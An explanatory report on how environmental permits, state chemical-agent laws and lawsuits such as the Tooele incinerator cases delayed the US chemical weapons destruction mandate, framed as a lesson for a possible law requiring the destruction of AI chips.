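# Environmental permits and lawsuits as a cause of delay in mandated weapons destruction: US chemical weapons and a possible AI chip destruction law

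## What did Congress order in 1985, and which environmental laws applied?

During the twentieth century the United States built up more than 31,000 tons of chemical weapons agent, chiefly mustard, which blisters skin and lungs, and the nerve agents sarin and VX. In November 1985 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to destroy the whole stockpile by 30 September 1994. Workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last munition on 7 July 2023, almost 29 years after the deadline. In the years between, state agencies had to license each mainland plant under hazardous-waste law, and opponents of incineration sued over the plants at Tooele in Utah, Anniston in Alabama and Umatilla in Oregon.

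A treaty limiting artificial intelligence could require its parties to destroy some of the specialized chips that train and run AI systems. The United States would probably do this through a similar statute with a similar deadline, so people drafting such agreements have a practical reason to ask how much of the chemical weapons delay came from environmental permits and lawsuits.

### The destruction order

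In section 1412 of the Department of Defense Authorization Act for 1986 (Public Law 99-145, now 50 U.S.C. 1521), Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to destroy the lethal chemical agents and munitions that existed on the day of enactment. The original wording appears in the U.S. Army Chemical Materials Agency's compilation of the program's laws, *Public Laws Authorization and Appropriations Acts 1969-2007* (2006).

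Disarmament was only part of the purpose. Congress linked the destruction to the purchase of binary chemical weapons, a newer type that keeps two components apart until use. The Secretary could keep up to 10 percent of the old stockpile past 1994 if those purchases fell badly behind, or in a war or national emergency. Congress removed the link to binary weapons in 1992. The 1985 law also provided that if the United States ratified a treaty banning possession of chemical weapons, the treaty's deadline would replace the one in the statute.

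Congress required the Secretary to provide "maximum protection for the environment, the general public, and the personnel" involved, and to use safe facilities "designed solely for the destruction of lethal chemical agents and munitions". Because of the facilities requirement, the Army could not send munitions to an existing waste incinerator. It had to build single-purpose plants, each of which would need its own permits. Congress did not define maximum protection or say what to do if it conflicted with the deadline. It also set no penalty for lateness. From 1988, the Secretary only had to notify the armed services committees of an expected delay.

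The law defined "destruction" as demolishing the weapons, by incineration or any other means, or dismantling them so that they became useless for military purposes and harmless to people under normal circumstances. Making a shell impossible to fire would therefore not have counted if it still held mustard agent.

Most of the evidence suggests that Congress did not mean to free the program from environmental law, although Section 1412 opened with the words "Notwithstanding any other provision of law". In the same section, Congress told the Secretary to consult the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the destruction plan and to dismantle used plants in accordance with applicable laws. In 1991 it let him give states money to process and approve the permits. The opening phrase was still in the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* (2009),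 but Congress left it out when it rewrote the section in 2011. Unlike the 1985 text, the current text in the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* bars the Secretary from starting destruction at a site until the safeguards required by its hazardous-waste and air permits are in place, as approved by state regulators.

Congress also slowed its own order. In December 1987 it required an environmental impact statement (EIS), a full study of an action's effects and alternatives, for the entire program. It also withheld that year's procurement and mainland construction money until the Secretary certified a plan that compared disposal technologies and tested the chosen one at full scale. A 1988 act barred equipment trials at every other new plant until the one on Johnston Atoll, a US island in the Pacific, had proved the technology on live munitions.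 The Pentagon expected to finish that test by the end of 1990. According to *Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment v. United States of America* (2012), a ruling by the federal Tenth Circuit appeals court on the Pueblo stockpile, the Army had established by 1993 that it could incinerate the weapons. That left one year before the original deadline. The defense acts had set this sequence, not a state permit or a court.

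### A plant for every stockpile

A 1969 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2012), made it difficult to move the weapons. The Pentagon could not spend money on transporting lethal agents until the Secretary had found a national security need, health officials had reviewed the hazards, and Congress and the governors along the route had received notice. In its 1988 program-wide EIS, the Army compared continued storage, on-site destruction, two regional plants and one national plant, and chose on-site destruction.

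Congress made that choice binding on 5 October 1994. Under 50 U.S.C. 1512a, the Secretary may not move a stockpile munition out of the state where it was on that day, or into any state from outside. Unlike the 1969 procedures, the ban has no clause allowing the President to suspend it in a war or national emergency. The only exception lets the Secretary move munitions that are not part of the stockpile, such as old shells found later, to the nearest storage facility that has the necessary permits.

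Because of the ban, the Army could not ship munitions from a stalled plant to a working one. Any state agency that could delay one plant could therefore cause the Army to miss the national deadline.

| Site | Agent (tons) | Share of stockpile | Method | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooele, Utah | 13,616 | 44% | Incineration | 1996 | January 2012 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | 3,850 | 12% | Incineration | 2005 | 2010 |
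| Umatilla, Oregon | 3,717 | 12% | Incineration | 2004 | 25 October 2011 |
| Pueblo, Colorado | 2,611 | 8% | Neutralization | 2015 | June 2023 |
| Anniston, Alabama | 2,254 | 7% | Incineration | August 2003 | 22 September 2011 |
| Johnston Atoll | 2,031 | 6% | Incineration | 1990 | 2000 |
| Aberdeen, Maryland | 1,625 | 5% | Neutralization | April 2003 | February 2006 |
| Newport, Indiana | 1,269 | 4% | Neutralization | May 2005 | August 2008 |
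| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 523 | 2% | Neutralization | 2019 | 7 July 2023 |

The tonnages and shares come from *Chemical Weapons* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. *Chemical Weapons Destruction Completed at Two Sites* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) gives the closing dates for Umatilla and Anniston. The Arms Control Association gives both dates for Aberdeen, and *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy*, a military news item from DVIDS, gives the month in which Pueblo finished. Neutralization means breaking the agent down by chemical reaction instead of burning it. Congress and the Pentagon turned to this method in the 1990s.

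Tooele, Umatilla and Anniston together held 62 percent of the agent, so trouble at those three sites could delay most of the program. The Army agency that ran seven of the nine sites had destroyed about 90 percent of the stockpile by January 2012, a little over 17 years after the original deadline, according to PEO ACWA (2026), the office responsible for the other two sites. Those two, Pueblo and Blue Grass, did not use incinerators as their main plants and took another eleven and a half years to destroy the rest. The 29-year delay is therefore the delay for the last munition, and it overstates the delay for most of the stockpile.

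### The deadlines

Congress repeatedly moved the completion date, as did the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons.

| Date of change | Law or treaty step | Deadline for complete destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1985 | Public Law 99-145, section 1412 | 30 September 1994, or the date in a later treaty |
| 29 September 1988 | Public Law 100-456, section 118 | 30 April 1997 |
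| 5 December 1991 | Public Law 102-190, section 151 | 31 July 1999 |
| 23 October 1992 | Public Law 102-484, section 171 | 31 December 2004 |
| 29 April 1997 | CWC enters into force | 29 April 2007 |
| 2006 | Five-year extension under the CWC | 29 April 2012 |
| 13 November 2007 | Public Law 110-116, section 8119 (repealed in 2011) | 31 December 2017 |
| 7 January 2011 | Public Law 111-383, section 1421 | The CWC date, but no later than 31 December 2017 |
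| 25 November 2015 | Public Law 114-92, section 1411 | The CWC date, but no later than 31 December 2023 |
| After the 2012 date passed | Final completion date under the CWC | 30 September 2023 |

By October 1992 Congress had extended the deadline by more than ten years. No full-scale plant on the mainland had begun to destroy weapons by then, and the Johnston Atoll trials were still under way, so disputes over operating plants cannot explain the extension. Permit work might explain part of it, since a plant needs its hazardous-waste permit before construction starts.

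The CWC added deadlines that the United States could not change alone. Before the final deadline, it required the destruction of 1 percent of the stockpile by April 2000, 20 percent by April 2002 and 45 percent by April 2004. GAO reported that the United States met the first two deadlines early, in September 1997 and July 2001. It needed an extension for the 45 percent mark, which the Army announced it had reached in June 2007, according to EHS Today's *U.S. Army Reaches Major Chemical Weapons Convention Milestone* (2007).

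The treaty allowed the final date to be extended by up to five years, and the United States received all five in 2006. In April of that year, the Secretary of Defense had already told Congress that the country would miss the extended date too. Congress still declared in January 2008, in a finding preserved in the U.S. Code, that U.S. law required completion by April 2012. A tenth of the stockpile remained when that date passed. The 2023 deadlines were the first that the program met for the whole stockpile.

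### The environmental laws

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) applied most directly to the plants. It governs the transport, treatment and disposal of hazardous waste, and anyone who treats, stores or disposes of such waste at a site needs a permit. Section 1412 cites it as the Solid Waste Disposal Act, the older law that RCRA rewrote. The EPA administers the act but may authorize a state to run its own program instead if the state's rules are equivalent and adequately enforced. The state's rules may also be stricter. State officials therefore made most of the decisions about a weapons incinerator, including those about the supervised test burns it had to pass.

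A state ordinarily cannot license or fine a federal agency, because the federal government has sovereign immunity and nobody may regulate or sue it unless Congress consents. Congress gave that consent for hazardous waste in RCRA and strengthened it in the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992, which exposed federal sites to state fines. Federal agencies must now obey an authorized state program to the same extent as any private person, including its permit requirements and the conditions the state writes into a permit. But a state rule can still be overridden if it obstructs the purpose of another federal statute. Colorado and the Army disputed that limit in the Pueblo case.

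The Clean Air Act restricts pollution from sources such as incinerator stacks, largely through permits that states issue under federal standards. The weapons program needed a permit under this act in addition to the one under RCRA.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to study the effects of any major action that could significantly affect the environment, along with the alternatives, and to publish the results before it acts. In the most serious cases, it must publish them as an environmental impact statement (EIS). The agency does not have to choose the cleanest option, and it does not need a permit under NEPA, but a judge who finds the study inadequate can halt the project until the agency fixes it. Opponents could challenge the Army's program at many points, because the Army based its choice of on-site incineration on the 1988 EIS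 and then produced separate studies for individual plants.

A lawsuit under any of these laws can last for years, and a plant might finish burning its stockpile before the judge rules. Plaintiffs can therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends an activity while the case continues. They must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. The Supreme Court stated the test in this form in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 case about Navy sonar training. Courts in the earlier chemical weapons cases used close variants.

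Opponents of a weapons plant have trouble arguing from hardship and the public interest, because stopping the plant prolongs the storage of the weapons. Storage carried a real risk, though a small one for any single shell. The Tenth Circuit noted that the Army had found 93 munitions that leaked among about 780,000 at Pueblo.

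## How did state hazardous-waste permits control the schedule?

A state agency could delay a weapons incinerator at two main points. The Army could not build the plant until the state issued a hazardous-waste permit, and it could not burn live agent until the state accepted the test results. Between 1990 and 1997, GAO repeatedly found that the Army had allowed too little time for permits. Slow or changing state reviews and the Army's own planning both contributed to the delays.

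### From application to closure

The incinerator at Umatilla, Oregon, had to go through the same stages as the others, beginning with the permit application. A RCRA application has two parts. Part A is a short form that describes the site, the wastes and the treatment process. Part B is the full technical file, covering the design, the waste analysis, the emergency plans and the plan for closing the plant.

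The documents for the Tooele weapons incinerator filled 14 binders, according to Bobrick (1993), *A Reasoned Response to NIMBY Opposition to Incineration of Chemical Weapon Stockpiles*. Bobrick was an Army lawyer who favored incineration and saw local resistance as a "not in my backyard" problem, so his complaints about the states call for some caution. He reports that the Army began filing permit applications in 1986 and that only Utah and Arkansas had issued permits by April 1993.

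Each state decided how quickly to review its permit application. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1993) found that the Army had considerably underestimated the time needed, partly because the states had no priority schedule for processing permits. Utah, for example, was due to issue a research permit in September 1990 for a method that freezes munitions and crushes them before burning. It said it lacked the staff and money to finish on time, and issued the permit in May 1991. But the Army also kept changing its applications. In 1991 it was still revising them to match design changes at Johnston Atoll, according to Bobrick.

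The states also wanted a health risk assessment, an estimate of the harm that a plant's emissions could do to people nearby. In GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997), Army officials said that nobody had fully defined the assessment's scope at the start and that it differed between states. Defense Department officials added that states had changed their demands well into the process, which delayed the final document. EPA officials replied that they had kept the Army informed as their guidance changed over five years, and had advised it to meet state officials early and agree on a method. Both accounts could be true, since the rules did change but the Army could have reduced the risk of delay by settling the method with each state before it began the work.

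The public then had 45 days to comment on the permit, and any concerned citizen could ask for a hearing. Bobrick attributed the delays up to 1993 to slow reviews rather than public participation. This is plausible, since 45 days is a small part of a review that lasted years. Opponents could also challenge a permit in court after the state issued it.

The Army twice started work before the public had commented. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1992) reported that the Army began burning munitions at Johnston Atoll under a temporary authorization and started preliminary construction at Anniston under a special authorization. The following year, GAO recommended that the Army submit its requests early enough for full public review. The Pentagon replied that it had done all it could and that the states set the final priorities. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

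In 1996 the Army signed the contract to build and run the Anniston plant, but full construction had to wait for Alabama's environmental permits. The permits also set construction details, operating rules and emission limits. Engineers needed a formal permit modification to change the design later.

After construction came a testing phase that the Army called systemization. In a 2003 report, GAO described the order of the tests:

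1. The contractor tests single components, then whole systems, then the full processing line with simulated munitions.
2. It runs a mini trial burn, in which it adds measured amounts of metal to a harmless substitute for the agent, called a surrogate, and shows that emissions stay within the allowed rates.
3. It runs surrogate trial burns, in which it destroys compounds that resemble the agent chemically.
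4. State regulators review the results of both kinds of burn and decide whether to approve them.
5. The workforce demonstrates its procedures in a final readiness review, and destruction of live weapons can begin.

Regulators could stop the schedule at the fourth step by rejecting the results, or earlier by halting a test. Trial burns took a long time even when nothing went wrong. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, the Army planned to spend June 2003 to April 2004 on surrogate burns alone. The number of burns varied by state, according to *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (Hinton, 1997), a senior GAO official's testimony to Congress.

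Once a plant was running, permit conditions affected its speed. Utah limited Tooele to half its capacity for the first six months of work on each type of agent. In 2001 the Pentagon lengthened its schedules for most sites. The reasons GAO listed included lower destruction rates set by environmental regulators and the time needed to switch between weapons. Umatilla, for example, planned four campaigns, two for rockets and two for artillery shells. Between campaigns the crew had to decontaminate equipment, reset the monitors or replace machinery, depending on what changed.

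Permit modifications continued throughout the program. At Umatilla, software and design changes required modifications that delayed the start of burning. The need to modify permits could also discourage improvements. In 1996 the Army identified changes that might save $673 million, including removing pollution filters at several plants, but GAO noted that the Army could not make some of the larger changes without state approval. GAO also recommended testing round-the-clock operation at Johnston Atoll, but the Pentagon refused because the necessary permit changes would have made the test uneconomic. The regulator there was the EPA, which had issued the permit in 1985.

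Finally, the contractor had to decontaminate and dismantle the plant under state rules. Delays at this stage cost money but could not make the Army miss a destruction deadline, because the weapons had already been destroyed.

### How much time the Army allowed

GAO reported in May 1990 that the Army had not allowed enough time for permits. GAO advised the Army to stop seeking construction bids until it had realistic dates for receiving the permits. It also advised the Army not to pay for extra permit reviewers at state agencies unless the money would speed up the work enough to meet the 1997 deadline and would not compromise, or appear to compromise, the reviewers' independence.

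GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1992) found that the Army was still waiting for two environmental permits. Between April 1992 and February 1997, the expected permit dates for the seven unbuilt plants slipped by three years or more, according to GAO. Utah took 17 months longer to approve operations at Tooele than the Army had estimated in 1992.

In a 1994 assessment, the Army saw a high possibility that states would use their legal powers to delay or block incinerators, and concluded that Congress or the White House might have to step in. Even so, its 1996 schedule allowed one to six months at three sites for any delays in permitting, construction, testing and operation combined. The Army probably had little choice if it wanted the schedule to show completion by the 2004 deadline.

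Most of that margin disappeared within months. The table compares the permit dates in the Army's February and August 1996 schedules, as GAO reported them.

| Site | Permit expected, February schedule | Permit expected, August schedule | Slip | Margin before the 2004 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anniston | By end of September 1996 | 31 March 1997 | 6 months | 1 month |
| Pine Bluff | By end of September 1996 | 24 June 1997 | 9 months | 6 months |
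| Umatilla | By end of September 1996 | 30 January 1997 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Pueblo | By end of March 1997 | 4 February 1998 | 10 months | Not given |

Hinton presented the same figures to Congress as slips in the construction schedule. The figures measure expected delay, because they are forecasts of when each state would let construction begin. The Army forecast no slip at Aberdeen, Newport or Blue Grass, where the permits were due in 1998 or later.

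At Anniston, a late permit led to a missed deadline. To finish by the end of 2004, the Army needed Alabama's permit by October 1996, and it expected to have it by the end of September. The Army later revised its forecast to March 1997, but Alabama's regulators expected to issue the permit in June or July. GAO counted this as a slip of about eight months. The schedule had one month of slack, so the slip delayed the end of destruction by seven months, to the middle of 2005. The Army could avoid this only by building, testing or burning faster than planned.

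Anniston finished more than six years after the revised forecast. The late permit was enough to make the site miss the 2004 deadline, but it explains only a small part of the total delay there.

The effect of permits was also smaller than several of the other slips suggest, because Congress was holding up the same plants. At Pueblo, Congress barred spending on construction until 180 days after the Pentagon reported on alternatives to incineration, so the Army could not have started building even if Colorado had issued the permit on time. The Army expected the ban to delay the construction contract by 15 months, which was longer than the 10-month permit slip.

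The same was true of Anniston, Pine Bluff and Umatilla in the early 1990s. Congress withheld equipment money for the three plants until the Johnston Atoll trials succeeded. The Pentagon then required another six months of full-rate operation before it would order the equipment, and GAO gave February 1995 as the earliest date for the orders. Even if the states had issued permits in 1993, the incinerators would not have been working much sooner.

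Tooele is a stronger case for permit delay, because the plant already existed. The Army's 1991 schedule, which GAO published, had Tooele starting to destroy weapons in February 1994, but it started 30 months later, in August 1996. Utah's extra 17 months would account for a little over half of that gap, although they are measured against a different schedule. Part of the gap came from the 1988 ban on testing mainland plants before the Johnston Atoll trials succeeded. The Secretary of Defense didn't certify those trials until August 1993.

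The Johnston Atoll plant ran late even though it had no state regulator. In its first months, its best monthly average was 13 rockets destroyed an hour, against a goal of 24. GAO blamed mainly technical and mechanical problems, including faults in conveyor belts, flange bolts and sliding gates. An investigation of suspect welds then closed the plant for six months.

### State laws written for chemical agent

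Besides reviewing permits slowly, some states set special conditions for chemical weapons. Kentucky's were among the strictest. Under a law in force by 1992, which Bobrick quotes, anyone who wanted to build or run a plant for chemical agent had to show that the technology was already proven in a comparable working plant. The plant had to destroy 99.9999 percent of the agent under all operating conditions, including "malfunctions, upsets or unplanned shutdowns". The applicant also needed monitoring data showing no emissions that posed any risk of acute or chronic health effects.

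The percentage alone was possible to meet, since Johnston Atoll had reached it in test burns of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. At that rate, about one pound of the 523 tons of agent at Blue Grass would survive. The other conditions were much harder to meet. No comparable plant had a full record until Johnston Atoll finished its trials in 1993, and it is difficult to prove in advance that destruction would be near-perfect during an accident.

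Kentucky also required the Army to show that no alternative to the proposed method existed or could be developed, according to GAO. The alternatives included neutralization and moving the weapons elsewhere. This requirement became harder to meet after the Army began its own research into neutralization in 1994. Another provision barred the state from issuing a construction permit for a hazardous-waste incinerator if a local court or the local governing body disapproved.

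Indiana named six agent compounds in its law and adopted the same 99.9999 percent standard and similar language on emissions. A bill before Maryland's senate in March 1993 was stricter in some ways. It would have required "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable alternative existed and limited each permit to six months, after which the operator would have needed a renewal based on its monitoring data. By 1997 Maryland also had rules specific to chemical agent.

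Utah relied on its state hazardous-waste list, which gave chemical agents the code P999 and the residues from destroying them the code F999. The federal list had no such entries. A listed waste and the residue from treating it generally remain hazardous waste by law until a regulator removes them from the list, even if tests find no agent. The listing made ash and other residues harder to dispose of, but it did not stop the Army from burning weapons in Utah.

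Bobrick thought some of these state laws were deliberate attempts to avoid issuing permits. The wording of the Kentucky law supports him, since the Army could hardly prove that nobody would ever develop an alternative. But it is difficult to say how much delay the laws caused. The Army never tried to run a stockpile incinerator in Kentucky, Indiana or Maryland, because it adopted neutralization in all three states. Congress had already ordered it in October 1992 to use another technology at those sites if it found one that was significantly safer and equally cost-effective. Local opposition to incineration led to both the state laws and the federal order, so the effect of the state laws cannot be separated from that of the order.

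### The failed test at Umatilla and the rejected test at Anniston

By 2002 the plants at Umatilla and Anniston were finished, and the states could delay them mainly over test results. In October 2002 Oregon's regulators temporarily shut down the Umatilla plant because its furnaces had produced unexpectedly high amounts of heavy metals during surrogate testing, and testing stopped until the operators could correct the problem. According to GAO, a failed mini trial burn pushed the Army's expected start of weapons destruction from July to December 2003.

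On this evidence, the permit requirements exposed a real fault. A mini trial burn tests whether excessive amounts of metals escape, and the measurements at Umatilla showed a problem before any nerve agent had entered the furnaces. GAO did not report which metals were involved or how far the emissions exceeded expectations, so the danger to people nearby is unclear. The five-month delay was not due to the shutdown alone, since permit modifications for software and design changes had also delayed the plant.

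At Anniston, by contrast, Alabama regulators refused to accept the test results for one furnace because a subcontractor had not followed the protocols in the permit. GAO did not report that the furnace had exceeded any limit, so it may have been working properly.

The refusal was still reasonable. The regulator uses the results of a trial burn to decide what the plant may do with live agent, so the burn is useful only if the operator runs it under the agreed conditions. If the regulator had accepted the results, it would have approved the furnace without the proof the permit required. The subcontractor could have avoided the delay by following the protocols the first time.

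The rejected test accounts for less than half of Anniston's late start. The Army had planned to begin destroying weapons in July 2002 and completed systemization in January 2003, about six months late. The plant then stood ready for another seven months, until August, for a reason unrelated to Alabama's furnace tests. The Army was dealing with complaints that nearby schools and residents with special needs lacked protection in case of an accident.

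## What did the lawsuits claim, and how did the courts rule?

Citizen and environmental groups repeatedly sued over the destruction program between 1990 and 2009. They argued mainly that the Army had not properly studied the risks of incineration, that its plants broke environmental law, and that safer methods existed. In the federal cases below, judges refused every request to stop the Army from burning or moving the weapons.

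The longest dispute in the federal courts concerned Tooele, which held 44 percent of the stockpile. It lasted from 1996 to 2003.

### The first attempt to stop Tooele

On 10 May 1996, the Chemical Weapons Working Group (a coalition opposed to incineration), the Sierra Club and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation sued the Army, the Department of Defense and EG&G Defense Materials, the contractor that ran the plant. The Army had finished building the plant almost three years earlier, Utah had approved two sets of test burns without chemical agent, and the next step was to burn live agent.

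The groups claimed that this would break several laws. They argued that the Army should have updated its environmental impact statements under NEPA. They also relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which limits how much of the PCBs in the rocket tubes a furnace may release. They brought other claims under RCRA, the Clean Water Act, section 1412 and Utah's nuisance law. On 12 June they asked the federal district court in Utah for a preliminary injunction against burning agent.

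The groups won a short pause. When the Army received its final permits, they asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that stops an activity for a short time. The Army agreed not to burn agent until the judge had ruled on the injunction. The pause lasted two months at most, because Judge Tena Campbell refused the injunction on 13 August 1996, after hearing evidence for nine days (Campbell 1996, *Chemical Weapons v. US Dept. of Army*). The plant began destroying agent nine days later.

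The plaintiffs drew much of their safety evidence from the prototype incinerator on Johnston Atoll. The Army admitted that agent had escaped into the air there three times and that a spill had slightly injured one worker. A former safety manager in the Army Inspector General's office listed other equipment faults. Campbell gave his testimony little weight because he had no personal knowledge of many of the events and had not reported many of them when he learned of them. She also noted that the Army had built the prototype to expose such problems before opening the other plants, and had changed the Tooele design in response.

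The argument about dioxins was stronger. Dioxins are a family of 210 compounds, 17 of which the EPA treats as toxic, and nobody disputed that the incinerators would release some. Utah's regulators had estimated the health risk before they approved the test burns. An unpublished draft of their assessment included a scenario for a breast-fed infant, but they deleted it from the final version. They also replaced a scenario for a subsistence farmer with three based on a survey of local farms. The plaintiffs presented evidence that dioxin was especially risky for breast-fed infants.

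The Army's experts then calculated the infant's exposure and found it acceptable under EPA guidelines. Campbell concluded that the experts on both sides were well qualified and that the science was unsettled. This conclusion defeated the plaintiffs, because they had to show that harm was likely, not just that a hypothetical infant might be at risk.

The plaintiffs also wanted the Army to consider newer methods. The Army was studying three of them for sites that stored agent only in bulk containers. An Army expert estimated that they would take 6.5 years to introduce at Tooele, while the plaintiffs cited vendors who thought two of them could be working in about four years. No one had tested any of the three on munitions like those at Tooele, and companies had tried them on only small amounts of nerve agent. Campbell therefore had good reason to doubt that they offered an immediate alternative,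 even if the vendors' estimate was right.

Under NEPA, an agency must supplement an EIS when significant new information appears. Judges defer to the agency's own decision about whether the information is significant unless that decision was "arbitrary or capricious", a test the Supreme Court applied in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). At Tooele, the Army concluded on 13 July 1996, two months after the plaintiffs sued, that it did not need a supplement. It cited an 84-page report finished the day before, which the plaintiffs first saw as an exhibit to the Army's court papers.

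The plaintiffs argued that Campbell should not defer to a document prepared for the lawsuit. She acknowledged the circumstances in which it was written but deferred to it anyway, because it was detailed and the Supreme Court had accepted a similar late document in *Marsh*. The plaintiffs' suspicion was reasonable, but their lawsuit had led the Army to publish a written review of dioxins, alternative methods and the accidents on Johnston Atoll.

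### The risk of burning against the risk of storage

To get an injunction, the plaintiffs also had to show that the harm from burning outweighed the harm from waiting. This was difficult because the weapons were deteriorating. Tooele held about 30,000 M55 rockets, and the Army had found that about 1,000 of them were leaking. The stabilizer in the rocket propellant was also breaking down, which made the rockets more sensitive to shock.

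The Army's analysts estimated how likely accidents were during storage and during destruction, including earthquakes and plane crashes, and how many people they would kill. In the draft analysis that Campbell used in 1996, eleven days of storage carried the same risk of deaths as the plant's whole planned operation, which the Army then expected to take 6.2 years. On average, a day of storage was about 200 times as dangerous as a day of operation.

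The Army had revised the analysis by the time of the second injunction ruling, Campbell (1997), in *Chemical Weapons Working Gp. v. US Dept. of Army*. The draft had assumed that an explosion in one storage bunker would set off all the other rocket bunkers. The final version used a more realistic model and assumed a longer operating period of 7.1 years. It found that 34 days of storage carried as much risk as the entire operating period, so a day of storage was about 75 times as dangerous as a day of operation. The advantage of burning had shrunk by almost two thirds but was still large.

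The analysts also estimated that a one-year delay would roughly double the risk to people living around the stockpile. Campbell reasoned that an injunction could therefore endanger the people the plaintiffs wanted to protect. She also treated the destruction mandate, whose deadline was then less than eight years away, as evidence that the public had an interest in prompt destruction.

The Army had produced the estimates itself, but an outside body, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reached a similar conclusion. Its committee reviewing the program reported in 1994 that the extra risk from longer storage would more than cancel any safety gain from an alternative method, according to *Chemical Weapons Working Group, Inc. v. United States Dept. of the Army* (Porfilio, 1997), the ruling on the plaintiffs' first appeal.

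Another weakness of the Army's analysis, which Campbell acknowledged in 1996, was that it covered accidents but not long-term exposure to ordinary pollution from the stacks. She thought this mattered little because she only had to consider the period before a trial, which she expected to last about a year.

The trial did not begin until June 1999, almost three years after Campbell's first ruling. That delay was nearly half of the operating period the Army had predicted in 1996. Campbell had called the harm to the NEPA process minimal partly because it would affect only a small share of the plant's working life, and that reasoning looks weaker in hindsight. But a three-year injunction would also have meant three more years of storage, so the longer wait strengthened the arguments on both sides and probably would not have changed the result.

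### The second attempt, after the leaks

Burning began at Tooele on 22 August 1996. The first leak came the next day, when sarin escaped into two small enclosures around the air filters. In one, the eight-hour average was 3.6 times the level a person can safely breathe throughout a working life. Three employees had spent about 20 minutes in the other, where the level was lower, and medical tests found no exposure. The plant stopped processing rockets when the laboratory confirmed the leak on 24 August. It resumed on 30 August, after the operators changed the filter procedure and installed more monitors.

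Two more incidents stopped the plant that autumn and winter. In September, about eight ounces of decontamination fluid leaked through a cracked floor into an electrical room. In January 1997, sarin vapor reached an empty observation corridor after a control-room operator broke the plant's procedures. No judge ordered any of these stoppages, but the plant restarted only when the state approved.

The plaintiffs had meanwhile lost time through a procedural mistake. On 18 October 1996 they asked the Tenth Circuit appeals court to suspend operations while it considered their appeal. The court refused on 6 December because they had not asked the district court first. They returned to Campbell on 11 January 1997 with that request and a second motion for an injunction. By early February the plant had destroyed 11,472 sarin rockets, 38 percent of those stored at Tooele.

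Their most striking new evidence was a letter that Gary Millar, the plant's former general manager, wrote just after EG&G dismissed him. He said the plant had been only marginally ready when burning began, and he compared its management to that of Three Mile Island and the space shuttle Challenger before their accidents. He later testified that the plant was "inherently safe" and that his concerns were about internal management. Campbell believed the testimony over the letter.

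The plaintiffs also pointed to laboratory readings that seemed to show sarin in the stack gases. All the readings were below the level the instruments could measure reliably, so they might have been instrument noise. That level was more than 5,000 times lower than the permitted maximum.

Campbell refused the second injunction on 24 March 1997. She found that the incidents had harmed nobody and were normal for the start-up of a complex plant. The Army had also rescheduled the work to destroy the sarin rockets and bulk containers first. Sarin accounted for most of the danger from an accident in storage, so stopping the plant at that stage would have left the most dangerous part of the stockpile in storage.

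### Which laws could opponents use?

The Tenth Circuit upheld the first refusal on 22 April 1997. It also agreed with Campbell that several of the plaintiffs' claims could not go ahead, which narrowed the ways opponents could challenge an incinerator. Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. Department of the Army* (1997) summarizes the reasons.

The Clean Water Act forbids discharging chemical warfare agents into navigable waters. According to Quimbee's *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. United States Department of the Army*, a case summary for law students, the plaintiffs argued that agent from the plant's smokestacks would drift through the air into the water. The judges held that Congress had not meant the ban to cover stack emissions, because applying it to them would lead to irrational results and conflict with the Clean Air Act, under which Utah had already issued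 the plant a permit.

The RCRA claim failed because the judges concluded that the plaintiffs were really challenging Utah's decision to grant the plant a permit. RCRA lets citizens sue over waste that may present an imminent and substantial danger, but the judges concluded that the plaintiffs could not use this kind of suit to challenge a permit. Opponents who thought a permit was unsafe therefore had to challenge it through the state's own procedures.

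The plaintiffs also argued that incineration did not give the public the "maximum protection" required by section 1412, the program's most demanding safety standard. The Tenth Circuit held that Congress had not given private groups a right to sue over that duty, so citizens could not enforce it directly.

They tried to enforce it indirectly through the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows people to challenge a federal agency's final decisions. They also used the act to argue that the Army had not properly completed the trials on Johnston Atoll. The Tenth Circuit held that the Army's actions at Tooele were not a final decision under the act, so the district court could not consider either claim.

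Opponents did win a legal point in state court. EG&G was running the plant, but the original hazardous-waste permit did not name the company, and the Utah Solid and Hazardous Waste Control Board decided that EG&G did not need to be on it. In 1998 the Utah Court of Appeals held that the board was wrong about this but had acted reasonably in not punishing EG&G. The ruling confirmed that a contractor needs a permit, but it had no effect on the schedule because Utah had already added EG&G to the permit in June 1996, before the plant burned any agent.

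### The Tooele trial

The remaining claims went to trial without a jury in June 1999. On 14 April 2000, the court ruled for the Army and EG&G on all of them (Campbell 2000, *Chemical Weapons Working Group, Inc. v. United States Department of the Army*). The trial nonetheless confirmed several serious failures at the plant.

In March 1998, workers sent a bomb that still contained 75 to 80 pounds of sarin to a furnace. The system was designed to leave no more than 11 pounds. The sarin vaporized, the furnace overheated, and an alarm sounded in the duct leading to the stack. The monitors in the stack detected nothing, and an engineer testifying for the defendants concluded that the heat had destroyed the agent. In December 1998, a maintenance error let 140 gallons of agent leak into a sump, and a separate error kept the alarm from sounding. On 4 June 1999, a thunderstorm cut the power and the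 emergency supply did not start automatically, so the plant had no electricity for eight to twelve minutes. Agent spread into an area where workers did not expect it.

The plaintiffs also showed that the stack monitors had been wrongly timed on at least five occasions, which left gaps in the monitoring. From April 1998, Utah required an automatic system that stopped the furnaces whenever this happened. The requirement addressed one of the plaintiffs' complaints, but it came from the state, not the court.

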